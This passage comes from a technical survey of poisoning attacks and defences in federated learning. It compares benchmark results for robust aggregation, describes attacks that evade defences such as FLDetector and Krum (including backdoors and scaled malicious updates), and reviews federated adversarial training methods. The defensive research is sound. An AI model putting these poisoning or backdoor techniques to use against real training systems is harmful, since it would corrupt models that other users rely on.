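The accuracy loss from certification affects every user, even when no one attacks. At the largest malicious shares that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic, data poisoning lowered the accuracy of plain averaging on the same task to 85.1%, and model poisoning to 82.9%. Certification therefore lowered accuracy at least three times as much as the attacks did. This comparison covers only untargeted poisoning. Certification could still be worthwhile where a single planted error is unacceptable, as in a model that reads traffic signs, but a model that is wrong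 on a quarter of ordinary images would not be fit for that job.

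## How defences against poisoning perform in tests

The finding that certificates lower accuracy more than attacks do comes from an experiment with very few malicious clients. Tests with more of them look much worse for the defender. In 2021, Shejwalkar and colleagues concluded that federated learning is highly robust in practice, even with simple defences. In the 2025 benchmark *SoK*, Zhang and colleagues found almost no robust defence for non-IID data. Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding FL Defenses*, argued that many published tests make defences look better than they are. The three studies ran very different tests:

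| | Shejwalkar and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clients | 1,000 to 34,000 | 20 or 50 | 100 or 300, and 342,477 in one test |
| Clients per round | 25 or 50 | All | All, but 50 in the large test |
| Malicious share | 0.01% to 10% | 20% or 48% | Mostly 20% |
| Attacks | Tuned to each aggregation rule | 15 standard attacks, with averaged results | Two strong attacks, and one designed against a particular defence |

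### A few attackers among thousands

Shejwalkar and colleagues used three datasets. They divided FEMNIST, which contains handwritten characters from 3,400 writers, among 34,000 clients and selected 50 per round for 500 rounds. They divided CIFAR-10 among 1,000 clients and Purchase, a dataset of shopping records, among 5,000, and selected 25 per round for each.

Their data-poisoning attack flips labels. Training on more flipped examples gives a larger and more harmful update, so they pooled the malicious clients' data, added noisy copies, and gave each malicious client 20,000 to 50,000 examples, compared with 20 to 50 for an average honest client. Their model-poisoning attack trains the model to raise the loss, then scales the update to get past the aggregation rule. Plain averaging doesn't check updates, so they suggest multiplying the update by a number as large as $10^{20}$.

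Under plain averaging, the accuracy of the global model was:

| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

These figures come from the paper's introduction, where model poisoning causes the larger loss. The results section instead gives losses on FEMNIST of about 5 points for data poisoning and 2 for model poisoning.

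Shejwalkar and colleagues measure damage by comparing the highest accuracy that the model reaches in any round with and without the attack. One malicious client is enough to stop plain averaging from learning, so the model-poisoning column mostly shows how accurate the model became before the server first selected one. With 0.01% of clients malicious and 50 selected per round, the first such selection takes 200 rounds on average in a 500-round run.

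The measure is reasonable for an operator who saves the model regularly, notices the collapse and goes back to an earlier version, but it doesn't show that training survives the attack. With rounds as large as Gboard's, the collapse would typically come within the first two or three rounds, before the model had learned much.

The results for robust aggregation rules are more convincing. Shejwalkar and colleagues tested norm clipping, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean. When the share of malicious clients was realistic, no attack lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point on any dataset. When 1% of clients were malicious, most losses were still below one point. The researchers also ran the strongest model-poisoning attacks for 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients malicious, to see whether slow poisoning would add up. Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean were unaffected, and accuracy fell by less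 than 5% with norm clipping.

Random selection explains much of this, because it rarely puts more than one malicious client in a round. With 1% of clients malicious and 50 selected per round, 61% of rounds contain no malicious client, 31% contain one, and 9% contain two or more. When Shejwalkar and colleagues raised the share of malicious clients to 10%, the trimmed mean did worse than clipping on FEMNIST and about the same on CIFAR-10, although only the trimmed mean has a theoretical guarantee.

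Limiting the size of each client's dataset nearly stopped data poisoning. When malicious clients held at most 100 times as much data as the average honest client, they did negligible damage to the robust rules, while the effect on plain averaging varied by dataset. Shejwalkar and colleagues also simulated a cross-silo federation in which some of the institutions' users supplied false data. Even plain averaging withstood this, whether the malicious users belonged to a few institutions or to all of them. Shejwalkar and colleagues did not test a malicious institution because they considered that threat impractical.

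### Up to half the clients malicious

Zhang and colleagues' software, FLPoison, runs 15 attacks against 17 defences on two datasets (MNIST and CIFAR-10), with two training algorithms and with both IID and non-IID data, which makes 2,040 combinations. The non-IID data uses a Dirichlet split with $\alpha = 0.5$. Every client takes part in every round, so a malicious client is never left out by chance.

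Malicious clients made up 24 of 50 clients in the FedSGD runs and 4 of 20 in the runs with several local passes, which Zhang and colleagues call FedOpt.

The table shows accuracy averaged over the eight model-poisoning attacks, both algorithms and both kinds of data. The last column shows how often the seven data-poisoning attacks, most of them backdoors, made the model give the attacker's chosen answer, so lower is better.

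| Defence | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Attack success rate on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLTrust | 92.0% | 72.0% | 46.3% |
| DnC | 83.3% | 69.8% | 17.6% |
| Median | 72.5% | 68.8% | 54.5% |
| FLAME | 76.6% | 67.4% | 17.9% |
| Norm clipping | 77.9% | 65.4% | 54.5% |
| Multi-Krum | 57.2% | 64.6% | 8.6% |
| Krum | 58.4% | 60.2% | 9.0% |
| Plain mean | 62.4% | 57.2% | 57.9% |
| Bucketing | 38.5% | 41.1% | 63.1% |

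Without an attack, accuracy averaged 95.1% on MNIST and 71.2% on CIFAR-10. FLTrust did best against model poisoning, but it had an advantage over the other rules in that its server held clean data from the same distribution as the clients' data. Cao and colleagues found that FLTrust can fail badly when the server's data are skewed.

The ranking of defences changes for backdoors. Krum and Multi-Krum, which did poorly against model poisoning, kept the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 below 10%. With FLTrust the rate was 46%, though Cao and colleagues had measured at most 3%. They used a scaled backdoor, which FLTrust's rescaling neutralises, while several of the attacks in FLPoison don't rely on scaling.

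Zhang and colleagues conclude that almost no defence is robust on non-IID data. Their own CIFAR-10 results show that this depends heavily on the setting. Accuracy under model poisoning was:

| Defence | 24 of 50 malicious, IID | 24 of 50 malicious, non-IID | 4 of 20 malicious, IID | 4 of 20 malicious, non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLTrust | 75.4% | 69.3% | 72.7% | 70.8% |
| DnC | 75.2% | 52.3% | 76.5% | 75.4% |
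| Median | 71.4% | 61.0% | 71.7% | 71.0% |
| Multi-Krum | 67.1% | 46.0% | 73.6% | 71.5% |
| Plain mean | 57.4% | 51.1% | 63.5% | 56.8% |

With 4 of 20 clients malicious, DnC, the median and Multi-Krum lost at most two points of accuracy when the data became non-IID. With 24 of 50 malicious, they lost 10 to 23 points. On non-IID MNIST, however, the median reached only 59.7% and Multi-Krum 47.0%, even with 4 of 20 malicious. FLTrust reached 90.8%, close to the 91.4% average without an attack.

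Zhang and colleagues also report in their benchmark that model poisoning does more damage under FedSGD than under FedOpt, which they attribute to frequent aggregation letting small malicious changes accumulate. But the FedSGD runs also had more than twice the share of malicious clients, so the effect of frequent aggregation cannot be separated from the effect of the larger malicious share.

### Why bucketing did so badly

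Bucketing came last in the benchmark, behind plain averaging, although Karimireddy and colleagues had proved that it helps on non-IID data and had shown this in tests. Part of the reason is that the benchmark used it outside the conditions of the proof. Zhang and colleagues list the condition as $2f+2 < n/s$, where $s$ is the bucket size. With buckets of two, the smallest useful size, it fails in both settings:

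- **24 of 50 malicious.** The condition requires 50 to be less than 25. On average, 73% of the 25 buckets contain at least one malicious update, so bucketing turns a malicious minority into a large majority.
- **4 of 20 malicious.** The condition requires 10 to be less than 10. Krum, the rule that the benchmark applies to the bucket averages, can tolerate three bad inputs among ten. In 69% of shuffles, the four malicious updates land in four different buckets.

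Krum requires $n > 2f+2$, where $n$ is the number of clients and $f$ the number of malicious ones. With 24 malicious clients out of 50, this condition narrowly fails. Krum could then easily select one of several identical malicious updates, which is the weakness that inner product manipulation exploits. Bulyan would need 99 clients to tolerate 24 malicious ones. Half of the benchmark therefore tests several rules outside the conditions in which they are claimed to work.

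Broken conditions don't explain every poor result, however. On IID digits with 24 of 50 clients malicious, clean accuracy under the seven data-poisoning attacks was 95.2% with plain averaging and 94.5% with Krum, but only 45.3% with bucketing, which combines the two. Most of these attacks try to preserve clean accuracy, so the drop suggests a problem with the benchmark's settings or code. For example, if the software passed $f = 24$ on to Krum along with the 25 bucket averages, Krum would have to count $25-24-2 = -1$ neighbours. The result is weak evidence against bucketing in a federation that meets its conditions.

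### What averages over attacks hide

The worst result is the best measure of a defence, because a real attacker would use whichever attack works best. Suppose a model's accuracy with one defence is 70% under seven attacks and 10% under an eighth, while its accuracy with another defence is 62% under all eight. The first defence has the higher average, 62.5%, but an attacker who tries all eight attacks can reduce the model's accuracy to 10%.

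The eight attacks also differ greatly in strength. On CIFAR-10, random noise, sign flipping and Fang and colleagues' attack cut average accuracy from 71.2% to between 50% and 54%, while the other five left it above 65%. A defence's average on that dataset therefore depends mostly on how it handles those three attacks, two of which are crude.

According to *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026), one reason results vary so much from attack to attack is that each family of defences relies on its own assumption about malicious updates. A defence's average result across attacks therefore depends partly on how many of the chosen attacks violate its assumption.

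An attack's strength also depends on its tuning. The attack from *A Little Is Enough* lowered average accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only 1.1 points in the benchmark, though Bulyan and Krum lost more than half of their accuracy in its original tests. Zhang and colleagues attribute the weaker result to the formula that sets the size of the shift, $z$, which they say needs manual adjustment. For 4 malicious clients out of 20, the formula gives a $z$ of about 0.16, whereas the original test used 1, and an attacker would try larger values than the formula gives.

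### How published tests flatter defences

Khan and colleagues looked for such problems in the literature. They reviewed 50 papers on defences from leading venues and identified six common pitfalls:

| Pitfall | How common it was |
|---|---|
| Datasets that are robust by themselves | About 30% relied on MNIST |
| Clients with similar data | About 50% used IID data |
| Slow training algorithms | About 40% used FedSGD |
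| Limited settings | Only 24% tested a cross-device federation |
| Naive attacks | About 40% used simple ones, such as random noise or label flipping |
| Unfair metrics | Only 4% measured results for individual clients |

They then retested three defences, including the trimmed mean, usually with 20% of clients malicious. With federated averaging, an attack that Fang and colleagues had tailored to the trimmed mean lowered accuracy by up to 50% on CIFAR-10 but by one or two points on MNIST, so a test on MNIST alone would have made the rule look almost immune.

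The training algorithm affected robustness even on MNIST. The attack lowered accuracy from 96% to 81% under FedSGD, which needed up to 2,000 rounds, but only from 98% to 96% under federated averaging, which needed 50. Faster training gives the attacker fewer rounds to do damage. Because 20% of clients were malicious in both cases, these results are better evidence that FedSGD is more vulnerable than the FLPoison comparison is.

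Results also depended on how the data were made non-IID. Fang and colleagues' method sorts clients into one group per class and gives each group extra examples of its class. Clients in the same group then have similar data, and all clients have about the same amount. A Dirichlet split gives each client a different mix of classes and a different amount of data. On Fashion-MNIST, at the most skewed setting of each method, the same attack lowered the trimmed mean's accuracy from 84% to 75% with the group split and from 86% to 59% with the Dirichlet split. Honest updates are more scattered under the Dirichlet split, so malicious ones are harder to recognise. A stronger attack, from Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, lowered accuracy with the Dirichlet split to 51%.

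The second defence, **FLDetector**, tries to identify malicious clients by predicting what each one will send. The server takes client $i$'s previous update and adjusts it for the change in the global model:

$$\hat u_i^{\,t} = u_i^{\,t-1} + H_t\,(w_t - w_{t-1}),$$

where $H_t$ is an estimate of how the gradient changes as the weights change. A client that keeps deviating from its predictions gets a high suspicion score. The server groups the clients by score, removes the suspicious group and restarts training. Khan and colleagues found that FLDetector identified every malicious client on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, without removing an honest one. On FEMNIST, where clients' data differ naturally, it identified none.

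They also designed an attack against FLDetector. A malicious client computes the update that the server predicts for it, then sends that prediction plus a harmful change. The length of the change equals the average gap between honest clients' predicted and actual updates, so the malicious client looks no more suspicious than an honest one. FLDetector missed some or all of the attackers in all but one combination of dataset, algorithm and share of malicious clients. It also removed honest clients in many cases.

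The third defence, **FedRecover**, repairs a model after the operator has discovered an attack and removed the malicious clients. The server stores all updates from the original training. It then repeats the training with the remaining clients, estimating most of their updates from the stored ones and asking for exact updates only occasionally. On MNIST, the attack lowered accuracy from 92% to 80%, and FedRecover brought it back to 91%. On FEMNIST and CIFAR-10, the recovered models remained 11 and 19 points below their original accuracy.

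Khan and colleagues compared FedRecover with training a new model from scratch on the honest clients. When FedRecover used exact updates in 20% of rounds, it reached about 76% accuracy. Training from scratch for 40 rounds used the same amount of communication and reached about 80%. FedRecover also needed about 200 gigabytes of storage for a small MNIST model, so training from scratch was better on both accuracy and storage in this test.

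In their largest test, Khan and colleagues trained a next-word predictor on the posts of 342,477 users of the programming forum Stack Overflow, with 50 users per round. Plain averaging performed much worse when 20% of users were malicious. Small malicious shares had no effect, which Khan and colleagues present as evidence that averaging is robust at large scale, though their paper gives the limit as 2% in one place and 5% in another.

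This result may itself reflect a weak attack. With 2% of users malicious, 64% of rounds would include at least one malicious user, and one is enough to ruin a plain average. An attack that had no effect in hundreds of such rounds was probably too restrained. The server's optimiser, Adam, rescales each step and may also have reduced the damage.

### Differences in the threat model and in the method

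The number of malicious updates per round explains most of the gap between the optimistic and pessimistic results. In Shejwalkar and colleagues' tests with 1% malicious clients, usually at most one of the 50 updates the server received each round was malicious. In FLPoison, 4 of 20 or 24 of 50 updates were malicious in every round. When Zhang and colleagues raised the number of malicious clients from 5 to 24 of 50 on MNIST, accuracy fell by about 35% under Krum, about 20% under FLAME, and about 1% under FLTrust and DnC.

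Shejwalkar and colleagues found that norm clipping matched more complex rules, and in FLPoison it had higher average accuracy under model poisoning than Krum, Multi-Krum, Bulyan and the trimmed mean on both datasets. It also takes little computing time. For a small digit-recognition model, Zhang and colleagues found that most of the robust statistical rules took 15 to 53 times as long to compute as plain averaging. However, clipping does little against backdoor attacks, which succeeded 54.5% of the time on CIFAR-10 with clipping and 57.9% with plain averaging.

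Other differences between studies come from their methods, because they remain when the share of malicious clients is the same. With 20% of clients malicious and several local passes, the trimmed mean lost one or two points of accuracy on MNIST in Khan and colleagues' test. In FLPoison, its average accuracy was 75.1% on IID digits and 48.8% on non-IID ones. The two studies used different attacks, data splits and training settings, and neither isolated the cause of the gap. Khan and colleagues' view that MNIST is intrinsically robust therefore holds only for some set-ups.

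Tuning and software also affect the rankings. FoolsGold crashed on CIFAR-10 in FLPoison because its settings did not suit the task, and the bucketing result may reflect a similar problem. The studies are not fully independent, since Shejwalkar and Houmansadr co-wrote both the 2021 paper and Khan and colleagues' review.

Few tests use between 1% and 20% malicious clients, a range that matters for an app that cannot keep out fake accounts. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* covers part of this range with an attack that is not among FLPoison's 15. According to the paper, earlier attacks partly cancel themselves out because they push in different directions in different rounds. Its attack keeps the malicious updates consistent from round to round, and it broke eight defences on five datasets without any knowledge of honest clients. The MNIST test that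 motivated the attack had one fake client for every five genuine ones.

As of December 2026, no newer benchmark appears to be as broad as FLPoison. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduced a standard test suite for backdoors because published studies used such different settings. A September 2026 survey by Raj P V and colleagues still describes datasets, data splits, attack settings and metrics as too inconsistent for easy comparison. Individual results from 2026 have already made parts of the FLPoison ranking out of date. Krum and Multi-Krum had the lowest attack success rates on CIFAR-10 in FLPoison, but a backdoor that Subramanian and colleagues designed to fit Krum's score succeeded almost every time against both.

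## Adversarial training across clients

Robust aggregation protects a model during training but does not defend it against adversarial examples afterwards. In *Delving into the Adversarial Robustness of Federated Learning*, Zhang and colleagues tested undefended models on CIFAR-10. The federated model classified 85.81% of clean images correctly and a model trained on pooled data classified 94.26%, but both fell to 0% under 40 steps of PGD. The main remedy is adversarial training, which the clients have to do because only they hold the training data.

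### Who makes the adversarial examples

Most later work builds on a protocol from Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues (2020), in *FAT*. It changes only what happens inside each client:

1. The server sends the global model to the selected clients.
2. Each client takes a batch of $B$ of its own examples and runs PGD on $K$ of them. It attacks its own current copy of the model, which changes with every training step.
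3. The client takes one training step on the mixed batch, using the gradient

$$\frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{j=1}^{K} \nabla_w L(w_i, x_j+\delta_j, y_j) + \sum_{j=K+1}^{B} \nabla_w L(w_i, x_j, y_j)\right),$$

where $\delta_j$ is the perturbation that PGD found for example $j$.

4. After its local steps, the client sends its update, and the server averages the updates as usual.

Adversarial examples stay on the client that made them. In the MNIST test, a client perturbs half of each batch with 40 PGD steps, so it computes about 21 times as many gradients as in ordinary training. Newer methods still have each client attack its own model. For example, in Xiong and colleagues' 2026 method, each client makes PGD examples against its local model and minimises a weighted mix of the clean and adversarial losses. It also trains a mask that filters the model's features.

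Zizzo and colleagues first tested the protocol under ideal conditions, with 51 clients that held equal amounts of data and all took part in every round. Robust accuracy is accuracy under PGD:

| Dataset | Pooled data: clean | Pooled data: robust | Federated: clean | Federated: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.15% | 92.76% | 99.09% | 90.92% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 89.33% | 80.35% | 88.67% | 69.41% |
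| CIFAR-10 | 75.20% | 38.58% | 70.29% | 35.59% |

They then trained on FEMNIST, where each of 3,500 clients holds one writer's characters, and selected three clients per round. Training did not converge when half or all of each batch was adversarial. It converged when clients started with 10% adversarial examples and switched to 80% after 200 rounds. The model then reached 72.28% clean and 33.69% robust accuracy, compared with 82.11% and 37.21% for training on the pooled data. Central training also failed to converge without a similar warm-up, so the instability does not come from federation alone.

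Finding the right schedule took repeated runs with different settings. Zizzo and colleagues point out that a real federation may be unable to do this, because nobody has ready access to the data. All their FEMNIST models lost a further 10–20% of their accuracy under attack when the test used 100 PGD steps and 40 random restarts. The researchers had not expected so large a drop and could not explain it.

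### Why unlike data do more harm here

Adversarial training adds a feedback loop to client drift. If a client has mostly pictures of cats, its model leans towards cats after a few local steps. PGD then exploits that model's weaknesses, and training on the resulting images can push the model further in a direction that suits only this client. In ordinary training, the client's images stay the same while its model drifts.

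Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Combating Exacerbated Heterogeneity for Robust Models in Federated Learning*, measured client drift as the distance between each client's model and the average model. On CIFAR-10, this distance grew as the clients trained against stronger attacks. In a test with five clients and skewed labels, robust accuracy declined late in training, which did not happen with pooled data.

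Rare classes make the problem worse. Adversarial examples take longer to learn than clean ones, and a client with only a few dog pictures has little to learn from. Zhang and colleagues studied a single client and found that its clean and robust accuracy were both lower on classes that were rare in its data.

With IID data, a model trained on CIFAR-10 using federated averaging and standard adversarial training reached 57.99% clean accuracy and an average robust accuracy of 31.95% over four attacks. With non-IID data, these fell to 46.84% and 26.79%.

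The comparison with ordinary training is less clear. In another set of runs from the same paper, non-IID data lowered clean accuracy from 78.80% to 61.10% with ordinary training and from 58.75% to 15.27% with adversarial training. The paper does not explain why the same method on the same dataset ended at 46.84% in one comparison and 15.27% in the other. On Fashion-MNIST, clean accuracy fell by three or four points with either kind of training, but the adversarially trained model also lost 11 points of robust accuracy. Non-IID data clearly reduce robustness, but the size of the loss depends on details of the set-up that the paper omits.

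### Changing the loss

Standard remedies for drift did not help much in Zhang and colleagues' tests. When they replaced federated averaging with SCAFFOLD and two similar algorithms, clean accuracy on non-IID data stayed between 42% and 48%, and robust accuracy stayed near 27%. Changing each client's loss function had a larger effect. TRADES, which trains on clean images and penalises the model if its output changes when PGD alters them, raised clean accuracy from 46.84% to 60.94% with almost no change in robust accuracy.

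Their own method, DBFAT, uses a loss with two parts:

$$\rho \cdot \mathrm{CE}\big(f_{\text{local}}(x'),\, y\big) + \beta \cdot \mathrm{KL}\big(f_{\text{local}}(x') \,\|\, f_{\text{global}}(x)\big),$$

where $x'$ is the adversarial version of the image $x$. The first part is the usual classification loss (cross-entropy) on $x'$. The second measures how far the local model's output on $x'$ is from the global model's output on the clean image. The global model combines what all clients have learned, so this term holds back a client whose own data are lopsided.

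The weight $\rho$ favours images that are easy to push across the boundary between two classes. If PGD needs $d_j$ steps to fool the model on image $j$, the image gets the weight

$$\rho_j = 1 - \frac{d_j}{\sum_k d_k}.$$

In a batch of four images that need 1, 3, 8 and 8 steps, the weights are 0.95, 0.85, 0.60 and 0.60. But in a batch of 64 averaging five steps, an image that needs one step gets 0.997 and one that needs ten gets 0.969, so the formula barely distinguishes images in batches of normal size. However, removing the weights lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 3.7 points and robust accuracy by 1.9, more than removing the global-model term did, so the software may scale the weights differently from the formula.

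The table compares DBFAT with other losses on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy here is accuracy under AutoAttack, a combination of several strong attacks.

| Loss | IID: clean | IID: robust | Non-IID: clean | Non-IID: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 58.75% | 22.09% | 15.27% | 8.63% |
| TRADES | 68.58% | 20.89% | 46.30% | 17.85% |
| AVMixup | 70.28% | 22.25% | 48.23% | 19.43% |
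| DBFAT | 72.21% | 24.25% | 52.24% | 21.20% |

DBFAT's lead over standard adversarial training on non-IID data is large only because standard adversarial training nearly collapsed. DBFAT beats AVMixup, the best alternative, by 4.0 points in clean accuracy and 1.8 points in robust accuracy.

*CalFAT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2022) traces the problem to differences in the mix of labels between clients. Suppose 90% of one client's images are cats and 10% are dogs. If a blurry picture could equally well be either, "cat" is the better guess for this client and is right with probability 0.9. An ordinary loss therefore teaches its model to score cats higher than dogs by $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$. A client with the opposite mix learns to score dogs higher by the same amount. Each model is right for its own client's data, but the server averages them even though they disagree.

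CalFAT builds each client's label mix into the loss. If $\pi_y$ is the share of class $y$ in the client's data and $f_y$ is the model's score for that class, the client minimises

$$-\log \frac{\exp\big(f_y(x') + \log \pi_y\big)}{\sum_l \exp\big(f_l(x') + \log \pi_l\big)}.$$

For the blurry picture, the added terms favour cats by 2.2, so the model itself can learn equal scores for cats and dogs. The client with mostly dogs learns equal scores too, so the two models agree. Each client uses the same correction when it generates adversarial examples. It needs only its own label counts, which it doesn't have to send to anyone.

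Chen, Liu and colleagues proved that, with enough data, this makes the clients' models converge to the same parameters. The proof assumes that a class looks the same for every client, which is false for hospitals whose different scanners produce different images of the same disease.

With very skewed labels on CIFAR-10 (a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1), CalFAT raised clean accuracy from 46.96% to 64.69% over standard adversarial training. Accuracy under 20 steps of PGD rose from 26.74% to 31.12%, but under AutoAttack it rose only from 22.47% to 22.91%. Results were similar on SVHN, a dataset of house-number images. Three of the six competing methods stayed below 20% clean accuracy, about what a model would get by always predicting the most common digit. The best competitor reached 58.41% clean accuracy and CalFAT 84.15%, but CalFAT led by less than one point under AutoAttack. Calibration seems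 to recover clean accuracy lost to skewed labels, but it makes the model only slightly harder to fool.

### Changing the average, or the number of local steps

SFAT, the method that Zhu and colleagues propose, leaves local training alone and changes how the server weights the results. Each client reports its adversarial training loss along with its model. The server ranks the clients by this loss, multiplied by their share of the data, and multiplies the weights of the lowest-ranked ones by

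$$\frac{1+\alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha = 1/11$, the factor is 1.2. In a federation of five equal clients, the one with the lowest loss gets 23% of the weight in the average instead of 20%, and the others get 19% each. Zhu and colleagues reason that adversarial examples have skewed the local model most at clients with a high loss.

With skewed CIFAR-10 data, SFAT raised clean accuracy from 58.13% to 63.36% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 29.17% to 31.66%. On CIFAR-100, the gain under AutoAttack was only 0.2 points. Favouring the clients with the highest loss made results worse. Applying SFAT to ordinary training lowered accuracy, which supports the idea that it corrects a problem specific to adversarial training.

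SFAT could also underweight clients with unusual data, since their losses may stay high. Zhu and colleagues traced which client got the extra weight in one experiment and found that it changed over time, but a federation with one very unusual hospital might behave differently. SFAT also relies on the losses that clients report. A malicious client can gain weight in every round by reporting a loss near zero, although the gain is small with a factor of 1.2.

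Doing more local passes over the data in each round reduces communication but lets the models drift further. Zhang and colleagues found that adversarial training converged very slowly with two local passes per round, and that 20 also slowed it because clients overfitted their own data. They settled on five. In 2021, Shah, Dube and colleagues proposed a schedule for federations with a fixed communication budget. Clients start with many local passes, when the global model is poor and drift matters less, and do fewer as training goes on. They reported higher clean and robust accuracy than with standard federated adversarial training.

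### Devices that cannot afford it

A federation may include phones that can train normally but cannot run PGD on every batch. FedRBN, which Hong, Wang and colleagues introduced in 2021, lets stronger devices do adversarial training and shares the robustness through *batch normalisation* layers, which rescale a network's internal values using their mean and variance. Adversarial images produce different means and variances from clean ones, so the network keeps separate statistics for each. Weak devices use adversarial statistics derived from those of the strong devices.

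In CalFAT's comparison on skewed CIFAR-10 data, FedRBN reached 47.80% clean accuracy and 21.33% under AutoAttack, about the same as standard adversarial training. That comparison tested how well methods handle skewed labels, whereas FedRBN is designed to spare weak devices the work of adversarial training.

In *RobQFL*, El Maouaki, Innan and colleagues (2025) varied the share of clients that do adversarial training in a federation of 15 simulated quantum computers. When 20% to 50% of clients did it, accuracy under mild attacks rose by about 15 points, while clean accuracy fell by less than two points. Sorting the data by label halved the robustness. Their models had only four quantum bits and classified three kinds of 8-by-8-pixel images, so the result is only a hint that adversarially training some of the clients can work for larger models.

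Memory is another limit, since adversarial training tends to need larger models than ordinary training. FedProphet, a 2024 method by Tang, Wang and colleagues, splits the network into modules and trains them one after another, so a device trains only part of the network at a time. A penalty in the loss keeps each module's output from changing much when its input does, which limits how much a perturbation can grow through the network. They reported about the same accuracy and robustness as training the whole network at once, with 80% less memory.

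### Adapters for large pre-trained models

More recent work starts from a large model pretrained on public images. *Lorica* (Qi, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses a variant of LoRA in which clients train only one of the two small matrices added to each layer. Clients share these matrices but keep the final classification layer to themselves, so each ends up with a model adapted to its own data. After adversarial training, each client continues training a few layers on clean images, choosing layers where this improves clean accuracy without reducing robustness much.

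Whether such adapters work depends on the starting model. In tests on a single machine, adversarial training of all 292 million parameters of a large vision transformer gave 62.18% robust accuracy, and training 1.15 million adapter parameters gave 62.98%. On ResNet-18, a smaller and older network, adapters lowered robust accuracy from 54.36% to 46.73%.

For the large transformer, Lorica cut the memory needed from 11.4 to 5.4 gigabytes and the time to upload an update from about 50 seconds to less than one. Training is still slow on small devices. One pass over the data took 1,380 seconds on the Jetson AGX Orin, a computer used in self-driving cars, so the standard 250 passes would take about four days.

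The federated experiments had 15 clients with mildly skewed data (a Dirichlet parameter of 10), and the researchers tested each client on data with its own mix of classes. On CIFAR-10, using a mid-sized transformer:

| Method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging, standard adversarial training | 39.25% | 42.50% |
| Federated averaging, TRADES | 50.12% | 43.39% |
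| DBFAT | 53.56% | 44.94% |
| Sylva (an earlier version of Lorica) | 59.03% | 55.03% |
| Lorica | 60.83% | 57.52% |

Qi and colleagues highlight a 55% improvement in clean accuracy, but that is relative to the weakest method in the table. The gain over their own earlier version is under two points. DBFAT beats TRADES by 3.4 points in clean accuracy and 1.6 in robust accuracy, which is useful independent evidence that its benefit carries over to much larger models.

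The robustness figures need caution because standard adversarial training scored higher under attack than on clean images. On CIFAR-100, it scored 12.45% on clean images and 25.27% under PGD, so an attacker would do better to leave the images unchanged. Either the attacks were too weak for these models, or the models had become so specialised in perturbed images that they no longer recognised ordinary ones. The savings in memory and communication do not depend on these robustness figures.

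### Sharing a little common data

If skewed data are the problem, the server can reduce the skew. In *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness*, Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2025) gave every client some images from a shared, class-balanced pool, and clients did adversarial training on these together with their own images.

In the main test, five clients each held CIFAR-10 images from only two classes. Clean accuracy was 26.67% without sharing, 62.40% when each client received 10% of the common pool, 70.09% with 40%, and 73.77% with all of it. The first tenth of the pool therefore brought most of the benefit. In a harder test, ten clients held one class each, and sharing raised clean accuracy from 10.97%, barely better than guessing, to 67.42%. The amount of shared data in that test was not small, since each client received 500 images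 per class, in total roughly as many as it had of its own.

Robust accuracy also rose, from 24.54% to 54.79% with 40% sharing, but Dang and colleagues measured it with the one-step fast gradient sign method and added random noise to the test images first. The noise disrupts the attack's perturbation, and an attacker who knew about the noise could compensate for it. They report beating CalFAT's 35.02% under the same one-step attack, but give their own result as 50.17% in one place and 54.66% in another. CalFAT's figure is almost exactly the one in its original paper, which did not add noise, so the comparison is weak evidence of which method is more robust.

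The improvement in clean accuracy is more convincing, and sharing is simple to implement. An operator that has collected trusted data for a defence such as FLTrust could share part of it with clients. But an attacker who controls a client would then also receive that data, and could shape the client's updates to agree with it.

### Certificates for altered inputs

Adversarial training gives no guarantee against attacks stronger than those in the test, whereas *randomised smoothing* guarantees that changes to the image within a certain distance won't alter the prediction. Like CRFL, it takes a vote among noisy copies, but it adds the noise to the image instead of the parameters. The formula for the guaranteed distance is the same, except that the distance is now the Euclidean length of the change to the image.

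If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, and the winning answer gets 90% of the vote and the runner-up 10%, the guarantee covers changes with a Euclidean length of up to 0.32. The usual test attack on CIFAR-10 may change each of an image's 3,072 values by up to 8/255, for a total length of up to 1.74. Covering that length with the same vote would require noise with a standard deviation of 1.36, enough to obscure the image. The certificates therefore cover much smaller changes than adversarial training is meant to defend against.

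Randomized smoothing is easy to use in federated learning. Clients train on noisy copies of their images, which still takes one gradient computation per image, and the server averages as usual. Chen, Kailkhura and colleagues combined smoothing with federated adversarial training in 2021. Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues found in 2022 that federated averaging gave larger certificates than clients got by training alone. Each prediction, however, needs many passes through the model, which is demanding for a phone. A certificate also guarantees only that a prediction is stable, so a model poisoned by malicious clients may have certified predictions that are wrong.

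### Malicious clients during adversarial training

Malicious clients can undo adversarial training, for example by replacing the robust model with an ordinarily trained one. Clients also have a selfish reason to skip the PGD steps, since doing so would save most of the computation and would be hard to detect for a server that sees only updates.

Zizzo and colleagues tested whether robust aggregation can protect adversarial training. They used 51 clients and the largest number of attackers that each rule claims to tolerate: 24 for Krum and the trimmed mean, and 12 for Bulyan. Against the trimmed mean and Bulyan, the attackers used the small consistent shifts of *A Little Is Enough*. Results on MNIST were:

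| Rule | No attack: clean | No attack: robust | Under attack: clean | Under attack: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 99.09% | 90.92% | not tested | not tested |
| Trimmed mean | 99.03% | 92.82% | 93.98% | 46.20% |
| Bulyan | 99.06% | 92.71% | 96.57% | 79.01% |
| Krum | 97.41% | 81.82% | 88.42% | 0.29% |

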